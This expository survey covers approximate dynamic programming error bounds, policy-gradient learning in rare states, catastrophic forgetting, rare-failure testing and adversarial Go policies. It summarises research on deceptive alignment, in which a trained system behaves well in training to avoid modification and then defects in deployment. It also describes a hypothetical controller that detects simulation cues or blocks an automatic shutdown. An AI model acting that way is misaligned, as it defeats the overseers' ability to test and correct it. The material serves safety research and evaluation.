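Researchers in approximate dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation approximately when a problem is too large for a table, have long dealt with the same mismatch. A learner fits its estimates on states drawn from a data distribution $\nu$, but its users care about performance from start states drawn from $\mu$. Early theorists avoided the issue by bounding the error in the worst state (a sup-norm bound).

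Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, explains why worst-state errors do not suit methods that learn from samples. Exact dynamic programming improves a policy in all states at once, so the largest error over all states is a natural measure for it. A sampling method can easily estimate an average over the states it visits, but it has no comparable way to find the largest error. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) moves to weighted averages for much the same reason, because supervised learning usually guarantees a small average error but not a small worst-case error.

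Averages bring back the question of which states to average over. Kakade restates the measure mismatch from his paper with Langford as a problem of supervised learning in which the learner may not know the test distribution. One of his guarantees covers runs of $T$ steps, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that no available change of action at any time step would improve the policy by more than $\eta/T$, on average over $\nu$. The policy then falls short of any competitor $\pi'$ in its class by at most

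$$\eta + T\,\lVert d^{\pi'} - \nu \rVert_1$$

where the last factor adds up the absolute differences between the competitor's visitation distribution and the data distribution. This penalty stays finite even if the data miss some states entirely, but it grows fast. With $T = 100$, a total difference of 0.01 already permits a loss of 1, the whole range of values. Kakade concedes that the bound can be very loose and hopes for much better results in practice.

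Much of the later work multiplies the training error by a coefficient. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, quote a typical bound of this kind from earlier work by Antos and colleagues. It concerns approximate policy iteration, an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round the learner estimates the action values of its current policy and then switches to the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate in each state. In the simplest version of the bound, the policy after $K$ rounds satisfies

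$$\lVert Q^* - Q^{\pi_K} \rVert_{1,\mu} \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(C_{\mu,\nu}\,\max_{k<K} \lVert e_k \rVert_{1,\nu} + \gamma^{K-1} R_{\max}\right)$$

The left side is the average shortfall in action values, with states drawn from $\mu$ and all actions weighted equally. The error $e_k$ measures how far the estimate in round $k$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation for the current policy, and $\lVert e_k \rVert_{1,\nu}$ is its average size over the data distribution. The term with $R_{\max}$, the largest possible size of an expected reward, accounts for the error from stopping after $K$ rounds and vanishes as $K$ grows. The fraction in front reflects how errors accumulate over time. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 19,800, so even with $C_{\mu,\nu} = 1$, the bound allows an average error of 0.001 to produce a shortfall of about 20 on the plant's scale of 100.

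$C_{\mu,\nu}$ is the *concentrability coefficient*, a number for how much more weight the states that matter can have than they had in the data:

$$C_{\mu,\nu} = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} m\,\gamma^{m-1}\, c(m)$$

Suppose an agent starts in a state drawn from $\mu$ and follows a sequence of $m$ policies, one per step. Each state then has some probability of being the agent's state after those $m$ steps, and $c(m)$ is the largest ratio of this probability to the state's probability under $\nu$, over all states and all policy sequences. The weights in the sum add up to 1, so $C_{\mu,\nu}$ is a weighted average of the values $c(m)$.

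Rémi Munos had introduced a simpler coefficient. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) describes it as the largest ratio of any one-step transition's probability to the weight of the state it leads to. If the data cover all $N$ states evenly, the coefficient lies between 1 and $N$. For the plant it is 3, so a designer who could sample all three states equally often would have little reason to worry about a change of distribution. In backgammon the upper limit is about $10^{20}$.

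### Which states the data must cover

These coefficients cover every possible policy, so a single bad policy can make them infinite. Suppose the plant's data come from an optimal controller. The state *ruined* never appears, so $\nu(\text{ruined}) = 0$. No good controller would reach *ruined*, but one possible policy ignores the alarm and gets there one step after *warning*. The ratio for that step is infinite, and so is the coefficient.

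Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, compares the coefficients behind several algorithms. He ranks one coefficient above another if it is finite whenever the other is and there are also processes in which only the better one is finite. The best, $C_{\pi^*}$, considers only an optimal policy. It is the smallest number for which

$$d^{\pi^*}_\mu(s) \le C_{\pi^*}\,\nu(s) \quad \text{in every state } s$$

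where $d^{\pi^*}_\mu$ is the optimal policy's visitation distribution from the start states $\mu$. The table lists four coefficients from best to worst, with their values for a plant that starts in *warning* after training on data from an optimal controller in the ordinary plant.

| Coefficient | What the data must cover | Value in the plant | An algorithm with such a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
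| $C_{\pi^*}$ | States an optimal policy visits, pooled over time | about 1,011 | Conservative policy iteration |
| $C^{(1)}_{\pi^*}$ | The same states, with a separate ratio for each time step | about 1,011 | Policy search by dynamic programming |
| $C^{(1)}$ | States any sequence of policies can reach | infinite | Approximate policy iteration |
| $C^{(2)}$ | The same, with more weight on late steps | infinite | Approximate policy iteration |

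$C^{(2)}$ has the same form as the coefficient in the bound above. Scherrer's *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* shows with a small example how far the coefficients can differ. From a single start state, infinitely many actions each lead with certainty to a different state. No data distribution can give all of those states a fixed minimum weight, so $C^{(2)}$ is always infinite. But if the data follow the optimal policy's visits, $C_{\pi^*}$ is 1.

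Getting the better coefficient can take more computing time. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration blends each new policy with the old ones. Scherrer gives its number of iterations as of the order of $1/e^2$ for a per-iteration error $e$, compared with about $\log(1/e)$ for approximate policy iteration. Ignoring factors that depend on $\gamma$, an error of $e = 0.001$ means a million iterations for the conservative method and about seven for the other. Policy search by dynamic programming achieves nearly the same guarantee as the conservative method at the faster rate, but it has to store every policy it generates.

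A small $C_{\pi^*}$ tightens the bound only on the average return from $\mu$. If the plant starts in *running* and the data come from an optimal controller, $C_{\pi^*}$ equals 1, the best possible value. The theorem then guarantees a small average shortfall from *running*, which every controller for this plant already has. To learn anything about alarms, the designer has to put weight on the warning state in $\mu$, which raises the coefficient to about 1,000.

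Farahmand and colleagues replace the largest ratio with the root mean square of the ratios, taken over the data. Their example is a chain of 1,000 states whose only policy drifts toward one end. With evenly spread data, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, but the root mean square approaches only $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) later placed both kinds of coefficient in a single family. The root mean square is still infinite if some future states cannot appear in the data.

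Farahmand and colleagues take their result to mean that a region with a large ratio adds little to the loss if the data distribution gives it little probability. That is true for a given root-mean-square error, which their bound uses, but not for a given average error. For the plant controller that ignores alarms, the coefficient compares training visits to the warning state, where all the loss arises, with visits to that state when the controller starts there. The coefficient is 1,011 for average error and 3.2 for root-mean-square error. But the average action loss in training is 0.00098, while the root-mean-square action loss is 0.31, so multiplying each coefficient by its matching loss and by the 100 discounted steps of a run gives 99 in both cases. The smaller coefficient requires a stricter measure of error, which already gives extra weight to rare, large mistakes.

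### States that a good policy only passes through

Even a condition on $C_{\pi^*}$ may seem too strong. In an infinite run without discounting, a good policy may pass through some states on its way to a rewarding region and never return. The long-run fraction of time it spends in those states is zero, so one might expect a learner not to need data on them.

Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that it cannot, if the guarantee is to depend only on properties of the policy the learner competes with. The learner is offline, so it has a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out, and it aims for the highest average reward per step.

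A two-state example illustrates the difficulty. The good state pays 1 per step and the bad one pays 0. Each has a *stay* action and a *leave* action, but *leave* usually does nothing, succeeding with probability $1/m$ in the good state and $1/T$ in the bad one, where $m$ may be enormous. The best policy stays in the good state and leaves the bad one, so its long-run share of time in the bad state is zero. Suppose the dataset has $m$ samples of each action in the good state and $T$ samples of each action in the bad one. With a probability of about 13%, no sample shows a successful exit from either state. *Stay* and *leave* then look identical, and a learner that picks one action per state at random has a one-in-four chance of leaving the good state and staying in the bad one. That policy has a long-run average reward of 0.

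The loss comes from failing to get back to the good state after leaving it, and data from the good state contain no information about how to do that. A policy that chooses *leave* in both states loses only about $T/m$, because it soon gets back. In a discounted problem, failing to get back would lower the return only slightly. With $m = 100{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy that leaves the good state and stays in the bad one has a return of 99.90 when it starts in the good state, the same as the controller that ignores every alarm.

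Their general theorem also covers policies that randomize, which might otherwise stumble on the way back. Let $T \ge 4$ bound the expected time that the best policy needs to reach a suitably chosen central state from anywhere. Take any failure probability $\delta$ up to $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001, and any $m$, however large. Zurek and colleagues construct a family of environments and a dataset size with at least

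$$m\,d^*(s) + \frac{T}{6}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples of the best policy's action in each state $s$, where $d^*(s)$ is its long-run share of time there. Every algorithm then has, in at least one of these environments, a probability of at least $\delta$ of losing more than half of the maximum reward. Raising $m$ does not lower that probability.

Their positive result is encouraging because the algorithm needs only on the order of $T^2$ samples from the passing states, up to logarithmic factors, after which its loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers its estimate for any action on which it has few samples. The result assumes that ruin is never permanent, so that some policy can always get back to the rewarding states. The plant violates that assumption, since nothing leads out of *ruined*.

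### A policy that can tell it is in training

Better coverage solves the problem only if the policy treats a training state and its counterpart in deployment as the same state. If even one observation reliably differs between training and deployment, training never reaches any deployment state.

Suppose the plant's simulator reports temperatures to one decimal place and the real sensors report three. A controller could close the valve during an alarm if the temperature readings have one decimal place, and ignore the alarm otherwise. Its return gap in the simulator would be zero. Starting every simulated run with an alarm would not expose this controller, though it would expose one that ignores all alarms.

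In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) describe how a policy of this sort could arise without anyone designing it. They call a trained system a mesa-optimizer if it itself searches for actions that serve some objective. That objective may differ from the one that training rewards. If the system can work out that performing poorly in training would change its objective, then performing well serves its present objective, whatever that is. They call this *deceptive alignment*.

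Their toy example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are two training runs and three deployment runs, and the robot has this information. If it goes to B in training, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three deployment runs. Under this second plan, which is better for reaching B, the robot performs perfectly in training and then fails in every deployment run.

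Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behavior. The system's objective must extend beyond its next parameter update. The system must be able to model that training selects it for a particular objective. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point. They separate whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and call their analysis speculative.

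Designers could try to remove every detectable difference between training and deployment, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is feasible. A system that solves new problems will meet inputs it could not have met in training. It may also run for longer, accumulate more memories or notice that its parameters have stopped changing. One of their examples is the factors of a very large number, which are too hard to compute during training but may eventually be published.

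They add that a system need not detect the difference. A robot that cannot tell which run it is in can head for B with a fixed probability and, if that probability is suitable, reach B more often on average than if it always or never went there. But such a robot also fails in some training runs, so its failures add to the return gap and the visitation-ratio bound applies to it. The bound cannot limit failures that depend on a cue absent from training, and it limits them only weakly if the cue is rare in training.

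The lemma treats a policy as a list of separate choices, one for each state, so a return gap of any size permits any choice in an unvisited state. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so the parameters that make it close the valve at a simulated alarm also determine what it does at a real one.

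## Does training shape behavior in rare states even where the bound does not?

A small return gap permits a controller that ignores every alarm, but training may never produce one. The bounds so far describe the worst controller within the tolerance, and training does not search for the worst. If half of the possible training runs would produce a controller that closes the valve, the engineers have an even chance of getting one, however badly the other controllers would behave.

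To judge the risk, the engineers therefore need to know what share of the training runs that reach the tolerance end with a controller that mishandles alarms. That share depends on how strongly the training algorithm corrects mistakes in the warning state, and on what the controller carries over from other states when the correction is weak or absent.

### How visits scale the training signal

A policy gradient method repeatedly changes the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The simplest version gives every action in every state its own adjustable score $\theta_{s,a}$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

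$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta_{s,b}}}$$

In their paper on policy gradients, Agarwal and colleagues give the derivative of the expected return with respect to one score. In terms of the discounted number of visits $n^\pi(s)$, it is

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(\rho)}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = n^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\right]$$

The factor $n^\pi(s)$ is the same one that weights mistakes in the return gap, so training barely corrects mistakes in rarely visited states.

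For comparison, the plant's controller now also makes a decision in the running state. A good setting gives a reward of 1 per step, a poor one gives 0.9, and the two are otherwise identical. The controller starts by choosing at random in both states. The table shows the gradients and the number of updates the controller needs with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1.

| Decision | Discounted visits | Action loss of the worse choice | Gradient at even odds | Updates until the better choice has 99% probability |
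|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting, in running | 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 | just over 50 |
| Valve, in warning | 0.00099 | 99 | 0.023 | about 5,500 |

The wrong choice reduces return about a thousand times more in the warning state than in the running state, but the controller visits the warning state a hundred thousand times less often, so the gradient there is about a hundred times smaller. The controller eventually learns to close the valve. But after about 90 updates, its return gap is already below the engineers' tolerance of 0.1 while it still leaves the valve open in nearly 40% of alarms.

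Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, derive the exact rate at which the return gap shrinks in the long run. They assume that each state has a single best action and that runs can start in any state. For a softmax table with $S$ states and $A$ actions, exact gradients and step size $\alpha$, their result says that after $t$ updates

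$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{S\,(A-1)}{A\,\alpha\,t}$$

This formula contains neither the visits to a state nor the action losses. The plant always starts in running, but a direct calculation gives the same pattern there, because every controller gets alarms. Each of the two decisions ends up contributing $5/t$ to the return gap. Since a contribution is visits times expected action loss, the expected action loss in warning is about 100,000 times that in running. Policy gradient training thus tends to spread the return gap evenly over the states, which leaves the largest errors in the states the policy rarely visits.

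Training keeps reducing errors in rarely visited states. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, the value of every state converges to its optimum if there is a positive probability of starting in every state. They leave open whether this condition is necessary. It may matter because low visitation acts like a reduced learning rate for that state.

Continuous maintenance, which prevents alarms at a penalty of 0.0005 per step, illustrates this concern. A controller that handles most alarms badly gets a higher return by maintaining continuously. As it learns to do this, it gets fewer alarms, so it learns even more slowly in the warning state.

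The factor $\pi(a \mid s)$ can also weaken the signal. A controller that starts out closing the valve with probability 0.001 has a gradient about 250 times smaller than one that starts with probability 0.5. If the controller already strongly favors the wrong action, training corrects it more slowly.

Some emergencies also require a long sequence of correct actions. Agarwal and colleagues study a chain of states in which only one of four actions leads toward a reward at the far end. If the chain has 600 intermediate states and the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter in each, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$, so it provides almost no training signal even though the return gap is at least 75.

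Different algorithms weight states differently. The natural policy gradient rescales each update by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy, and for a softmax table this cancels the visitation factor exactly. In the plant, it would change the scores in the warning state roughly a thousand times faster than those in the running state. But alarms must still occur for it to learn how much better closing the valve is than ignoring them.

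### Alarms that the learner never samples

In practice, a learner estimates the gradient from sampled runs. If a state has probability $q$ of coming up at each step, the probability that it never comes up in $N$ steps is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

The plant needs about 300,000 running steps to have a 95% chance of at least one alarm. If the controller chooses at random, it takes about 735,000 running steps to have a 95% chance of observing the outcomes of both actions.

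Suppose the engineers collect 100 runs, about 10,000 steps, for each update. In nine batches out of ten, no alarm sounds, so the estimated gradient for the warning state is exactly zero. In most of the others, a single alarm produces an estimate about ten times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but if training stops early, the warning scores will usually still be at their starting values, which then determine what the controller does when an alarm sounds.

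In practice, training often gives late states more weight than the exact gradient does. The exact gradient weights a visit at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Wang and colleagues point out that many implementations, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), collect steps in a buffer and sample it uniformly, without that weight. For the tank that overflows at step 459, the exact gradient gives the drain decision about 1% of the weight of a decision at the start, while uniform sampling gives them equal weight. A controller trained with uniform sampling may well learn to open the drain, even though a return gap of 1% does not require it to.

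Uniform sampling adds little weight to rare states, because alarms make up about one step in 100,000 with or without discounting. The estimated action values also remain discounted, so harm that appears a thousand steps after an action barely lowers its value.

Uniform sampling drops the discount weights, which introduces a bias. Wang and colleagues prove that it still leads to the optimal return for tabular policies, again provided that runs can start in any state. In their experiments with neural networks on two small grid worlds and a swinging two-link arm, uniform sampling often learned faster than the corrected method at lower discount factors.

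### Catastrophes that come back

A controller that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops producing examples of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the consequences for deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and the network trains on random samples from a replay buffer of the agent's recent experience.

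As the policy improves, catastrophes drop out of the buffer. Later updates fit the network to other states and also shift its estimates for the dangerous ones. Eventually the agent may cause the catastrophe again, relearn to avoid it, and repeat the cycle. A larger negative reward does not prevent this, because it has no effect once the buffer contains no catastrophes. Keeping all past experience does not prevent it either, because the dangerous states become an ever smaller share of the data. Storing the estimates in a table would avoid the problem, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

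Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and steps left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes past 1 falls off, so the best policy is to climb and turn back near the edge. A deep Q-network found a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. On Cart-Pole, a standard problem where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the failure rate levelled off above zero.

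Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. Half of its training examples come from a store of dangerous states and half from a store of safe ones, so dangerous states remain common in its data even after they become rare in the agent's experience. The learner then subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from its training target for any action that leads to $s'$, where the fear factor $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

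In Adventure Seeker, with a fear factor of 40 and a warning distance of 5 steps, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also prove that the penalty lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the optimal policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in the danger zone. For the plant, a fear factor of 40 would lower the return by at most about 0.04 out of 100.

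The method gave mixed results on Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model scored higher and died less often in Asteroids. In Seaquest they scored higher but died about as often as before. The method also requires someone to label the catastrophes and choose the warning distance. On Cart-Pole, a distance of 5 steps failed in some runs because by then it was too late to save the pole, so the final experiments used 20. The fear model also has no examples of dangerous states until the first catastrophe.

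A simpler remedy, sampling the stored catastrophes more often, did not improve on the ordinary network, which suggests that rarity in the data is not the whole problem. The networks in the toy problems had a single hidden layer of 128 units, so the experiments show that forgetting can happen but provide only weak evidence about how often it happens in larger systems.

The plant differs from Adventure Seeker because its alarms occur at random and continue no matter how good the controller becomes. A buffer of a million steps would contain about ten alarms, and about one in 3,100 training samples of 32 steps would include one. But once the controller reliably closes the valve, every alarm in the buffer is one where it closed the valve. The buffer then has no data to correct the estimated value of ignoring an alarm, which can drift upward until the controller ignores one again.

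### What shared parameters fill in

Forgetting is one effect of using the same parameters in many states. Another is that training in common states determines behavior in rare ones.

In an extreme case, the plant's controller also sets the valve in the running state, where an open valve gives a reward of 1 and a closed valve gives 0, and it has only one parameter, which sets the same probability of an open valve in every state. When that probability is one half, the running state contributes about 25 to the gradient in favor of opening, while the warning state contributes about 0.012 in favor of closing. Training therefore ends with the valve open all the time. Better exploration or more data would not help, because the controller with the highest return in this family of policies always keeps the valve open, which ruins the plant at the first alarm.

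A neural network that receives the alarm as an input can learn to make an exception, but only through the same small gradient as before. Until it does, it applies what it learned in the running state to the alarm state as well. That is wrong in this plant, though in many other problems the rule for common states is also right for rare ones.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a setting simple enough to analyze. The state is a list of $D$ numbers, which the system transforms by a fixed linear rule at each step. The controller adds a linear correction, and the cost is the sum of the squared numbers over the run. The best controller brings every state to zero in one step. If the training runs start only in some directions of the state space, infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest possible training cost,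 and they can differ arbitrarily in the other directions.

Which one does training find, if it starts from a controller that does nothing? The answer depends on where the system takes the state during training. If the system leaves the state unchanged unless the controller acts, training runs never leave the directions they started in, and the final controller still does nothing in the others. If the system instead moves the state through every coordinate in turn, the controller learns about all of them from a single start state. With $H$ the length of a run, its excess cost from unseen directions, as a share of the excess cost of a controller that does nothing there, is at most

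$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

For $D = 5$, this bound is 64% when a run has 5 steps and 0.6% when it has 100.

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to hover a simulated quadcopter. The trained controllers worked almost perfectly even when the systems started lower than in any training run. Controllers that succeeded from the training starts and failed from the lower ones also existed, but the researchers had to change the training objective to encourage that failure in order to obtain them. This is the best support here for the objection that a policy's existence is little evidence that training will find it.

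However, the pendulum and the quadcopter had an advantage that the plant lacks. An untrained controller lets them fall, so early training runs pass through the low positions that later serve as test starts, even though no training run started there. In the plant, a bad controller gets alarms no more often than a good one, so poor control early in training gives no extra practice with them. Razin and colleagues also note that current reinforcement learning often performs poorly from unfamiliar start states in real applications.

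Their analysis also casts doubt on the common assumption that training finds the solution with the smallest parameters. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero does converge to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). In the control problem, the smallest-norm controller does nothing in unseen directions, but in the system that moves through every coordinate, training finds a different and better controller. To predict what a policy will do in a rare state from a general preference for simple solutions, one must know which kind of simplicity the algorithm favors.

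### Incompetent and competent failures

The harm also depends on how a policy fails. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and acts erratically or uselessly. In a *malign* failure, it still acts competently, but toward a goal nobody intended. A benign failure can still do great damage, since "benign" means only that the system is not working toward the bad result.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe a benign failure in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a deep Q-network on their own version of Amidar, a video game in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. They then filled in a single segment before the game began. This left the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. The altered position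 could not be reached from the usual start, so the agent could not have encountered it during ordinary play in training. Witty and colleagues regard good performance in the states that a policy normally visits as the weakest form of generalization, and this agent showed little generalization beyond those states.

There is reason to expect malign failures to be rarer. Gradient descent makes a part of a network competent only by improving what that part does on the training data, so a part that never affects behavior in training does not become competent. A competent failure in a rare state must therefore use parts that training has improved, but for a different purpose. If this is right, training can easily leave behind arbitrary choices in unvisited states, but it would not easily produce elaborate plans that appear only there. People can also look for the parts such a plan would use while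 the network runs on ordinary training data.

This argument offers no protection to the plant. Ignoring an alarm takes no skill, so a benign failure is enough to ruin it.

It also does not rule out malign failures in more capable systems, because such a failure may require only a skill and a goal learned in training, even if training never included the state where the goal does harm. Suppose that a capable controller has spent millions of steps in the running state learning how pumps, sensors and switches affect the flow, and has come to pursue an open valve as its goal, which earns the full reward in that state. If an alarm then triggers an automatic shutdown, the controller can use what it knows about the plant to stop the valve from closing. The robot that Hubinger and colleagues describe similarly uses the same ability to navigate whether it heads for corner A or corner B.

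A separate question is how often training produces such goals. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training has more ways of arriving at deceptive alignment than at robust alignment. This claim about frequency could answer the objection, but it is based on reasoning about training rather than a count of trained systems.

### Evidence that would decide

To measure the frequency directly, the engineers could train many controllers that differ only in their random starting parameters and training samples, keep those within the tolerance, place each in the warning state and count how many ignore the alarm. They would run the same test on untrained networks. If both groups ignore the alarm about equally often, training has probably left the response near its starting point. If the trained controllers ignore it much less often, training in other states has helped. If they ignore it much more often,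 they have carried over a rule that is wrong in this state. Repeating the test during training would reveal forgetting, which a single test at the end can miss.

Distinguishing benign from malign failures takes a different experiment. The engineers could change the plant so that keeping the valve open requires an unfamiliar series of actions, for instance by moving the switch for the automatic shutdown. A controller that pursued an open valve would look for the switch and use it, while a confused controller would have no particular tendency to find it.

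Either experiment needs many trained controllers, because each counts as only one sample, however many alarms it faces. If 20 controllers all closed the valve, the true share that would fail to close it could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

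## What have experiments found in rare and unseen states?

The plant's engineers know which state is dangerous and can put a controller in it, but testers of a system with millions of possible situations usually have to find the dangerous ones first. The obvious way to find them is to run the trained system under ordinary conditions until it fails.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how long that can take. In one of their tasks, an agent had to keep a simulated human body standing. Each episode started from one of a large collection of poses. The agent earned more reward the higher it held its head, and a fall ended the episode with a large negative reward. Five agents trained for up to 300,000 episodes each. After training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, the least reliable once in 60,000, and the most reliable once in 180,000.

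The falls were probably avoidable, since the researchers took the poses from runs in which another agent had stayed on its feet. But never falling would have raised the median agent's expected return by at most 0.0009% of the range of possible returns. The agent's full return gap is unknown because the best possible return on this task is unknown.

### The cost of random testing

Testing for rare failures follows the same arithmetic as a learner's chance of never sampling an alarm. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below $p$ needs about $3/p$ tests without a failure, because a system that fails at rate $p$ has only a 5% chance of passing that many. To have a 95% chance of seeing the median humanoid agent fall at least once, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent had in training. Showing with the same confidence that an agent falls less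 than once in a million episodes would take about three million episodes without a fall.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that considers one accident bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of good driving. The company should release its self-driving car only if accidents are rarer than one per 100 million miles. Showing this by random testing would require at least 100 million miles of driving, and about 300 million for 95% confidence.

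Measuring the average return instead of counting failures does not help when failures are costly. Suppose the returns of single runs lie within a range of width $a$. The standard guarantee for an average of independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality, then requires

$$n \ge \frac{a^2 \log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. The penalty of 10,000 that the plant's designers considered makes the range about a hundred times wider, so the guarantee asks for about ten thousand times as many test runs. The penalty makes a dangerous controller's return gap larger, but it also makes that gap harder to measure.

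### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues found a much more efficient way to look for falls. They trained a neural network to predict, from the starting pose, how likely the agent is to fall. Such a network needs many examples of falls, but the finished agent rarely falls, so they used training records from earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often. The network also took as input how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions at the time.

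To search for a failure, a tester draws 10,000 poses, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs one episode from it. If the agent stays up, the tester repeats this with new poses. The search is efficient because evaluating the predictor takes almost no computation compared with running an episode. The researchers ran the same comparison on a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall.

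| Task | Random testing: median episodes to find a failure | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

The figures in the last column leave out the episodes that the predictor learned from, which had already been run during the agent's training. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours of computing time at random and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

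The method works if the pose and the agent's skill affect the risk more or less separately. Suppose the probability of a fall is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the pose $x$ and $h$ on the agent $\theta$. The predictor can then learn $g$ quickly from weak agents. It may be badly wrong about $h$ for the final agent, but the search still works because $h$ is the same for all poses and doesn't change their ranking.

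A simpler method is to retry the poses that caused falls during training. It usually took far fewer episodes to find a fall than random testing did, with a median of about 10,000. But one agent had learned to handle every one of those poses and still fell from others, so the method found no falls until the researchers went back to random testing.

The predictor can also estimate how often an agent fails, through a technique called *importance sampling*. The tester draws starting conditions from a distribution $q$ that favors dangerous ones and corrects for this afterwards. If $\rho(x)$ is the ordinary probability of starting condition $x$, and $c_i$ is 1 when test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

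$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\rho(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

A failure from a condition that $q$ makes a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if $q$ gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure, but its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of $q$. If $q$ samples some of those conditions too rarely, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes with this method, and 510,000 without it, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000.

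They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the results could not distinguish between those 36. Much longer tests showed that reliability did not improve steadily during training and that the final version was not a good choice. Expected return, by contrast, usually rises fairly steadily in deep reinforcement learning. We would expect this difference because the training signal is weak in rarely visited states.

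These results cover only failures that are rare under the training distribution, because the tests used the same distribution of poses as training and included no states that occur only in deployment. The predictor also depends on the final agent failing in similar ways to weaker agents, as the researchers acknowledge. It would be much less useful for predicting when an agent will competently pursue the wrong goal, because earlier versions of the agent may have lacked the skill to do so.

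### An opponent that steers into rare positions

The humanoid's starting poses came from a fixed distribution, but an opponent in a game can deliberately lead a program into situations it has seldom encountered. Go is a useful test case because programs play it far better than people do. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it.

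Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it examines possible future positions, and the number it examines, called *visits*, determines how strongly it plays. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but not read its parameters.

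Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After they added a fixed rule to prevent this, they trained a new adversary that exploited a different weakness, and its attack also worked without the rule. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a move can take over an hour. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

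The adversary is otherwise a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a group of stones that connects in a loop, then slowly surrounding that group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person can easily see the threat and learn the attack. A Go expert on the team used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

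These looped groups are normally very rare. In self-play, the same program plays both sides and chooses moves that it rates highly. The adversary plays moves that look bad from the start, gives up most of the board, and takes more than a hundred moves to close the trap. An opponent that rates moves as KataGo does is unlikely to play this way, so KataGo had little training against it.

For KataGo, the opponent is part of the environment, so a new opponent changes the transition probabilities. The visitation-ratio bound assumes that these stay fixed. Here the opponent also chooses the change that most harms KataGo's performance.

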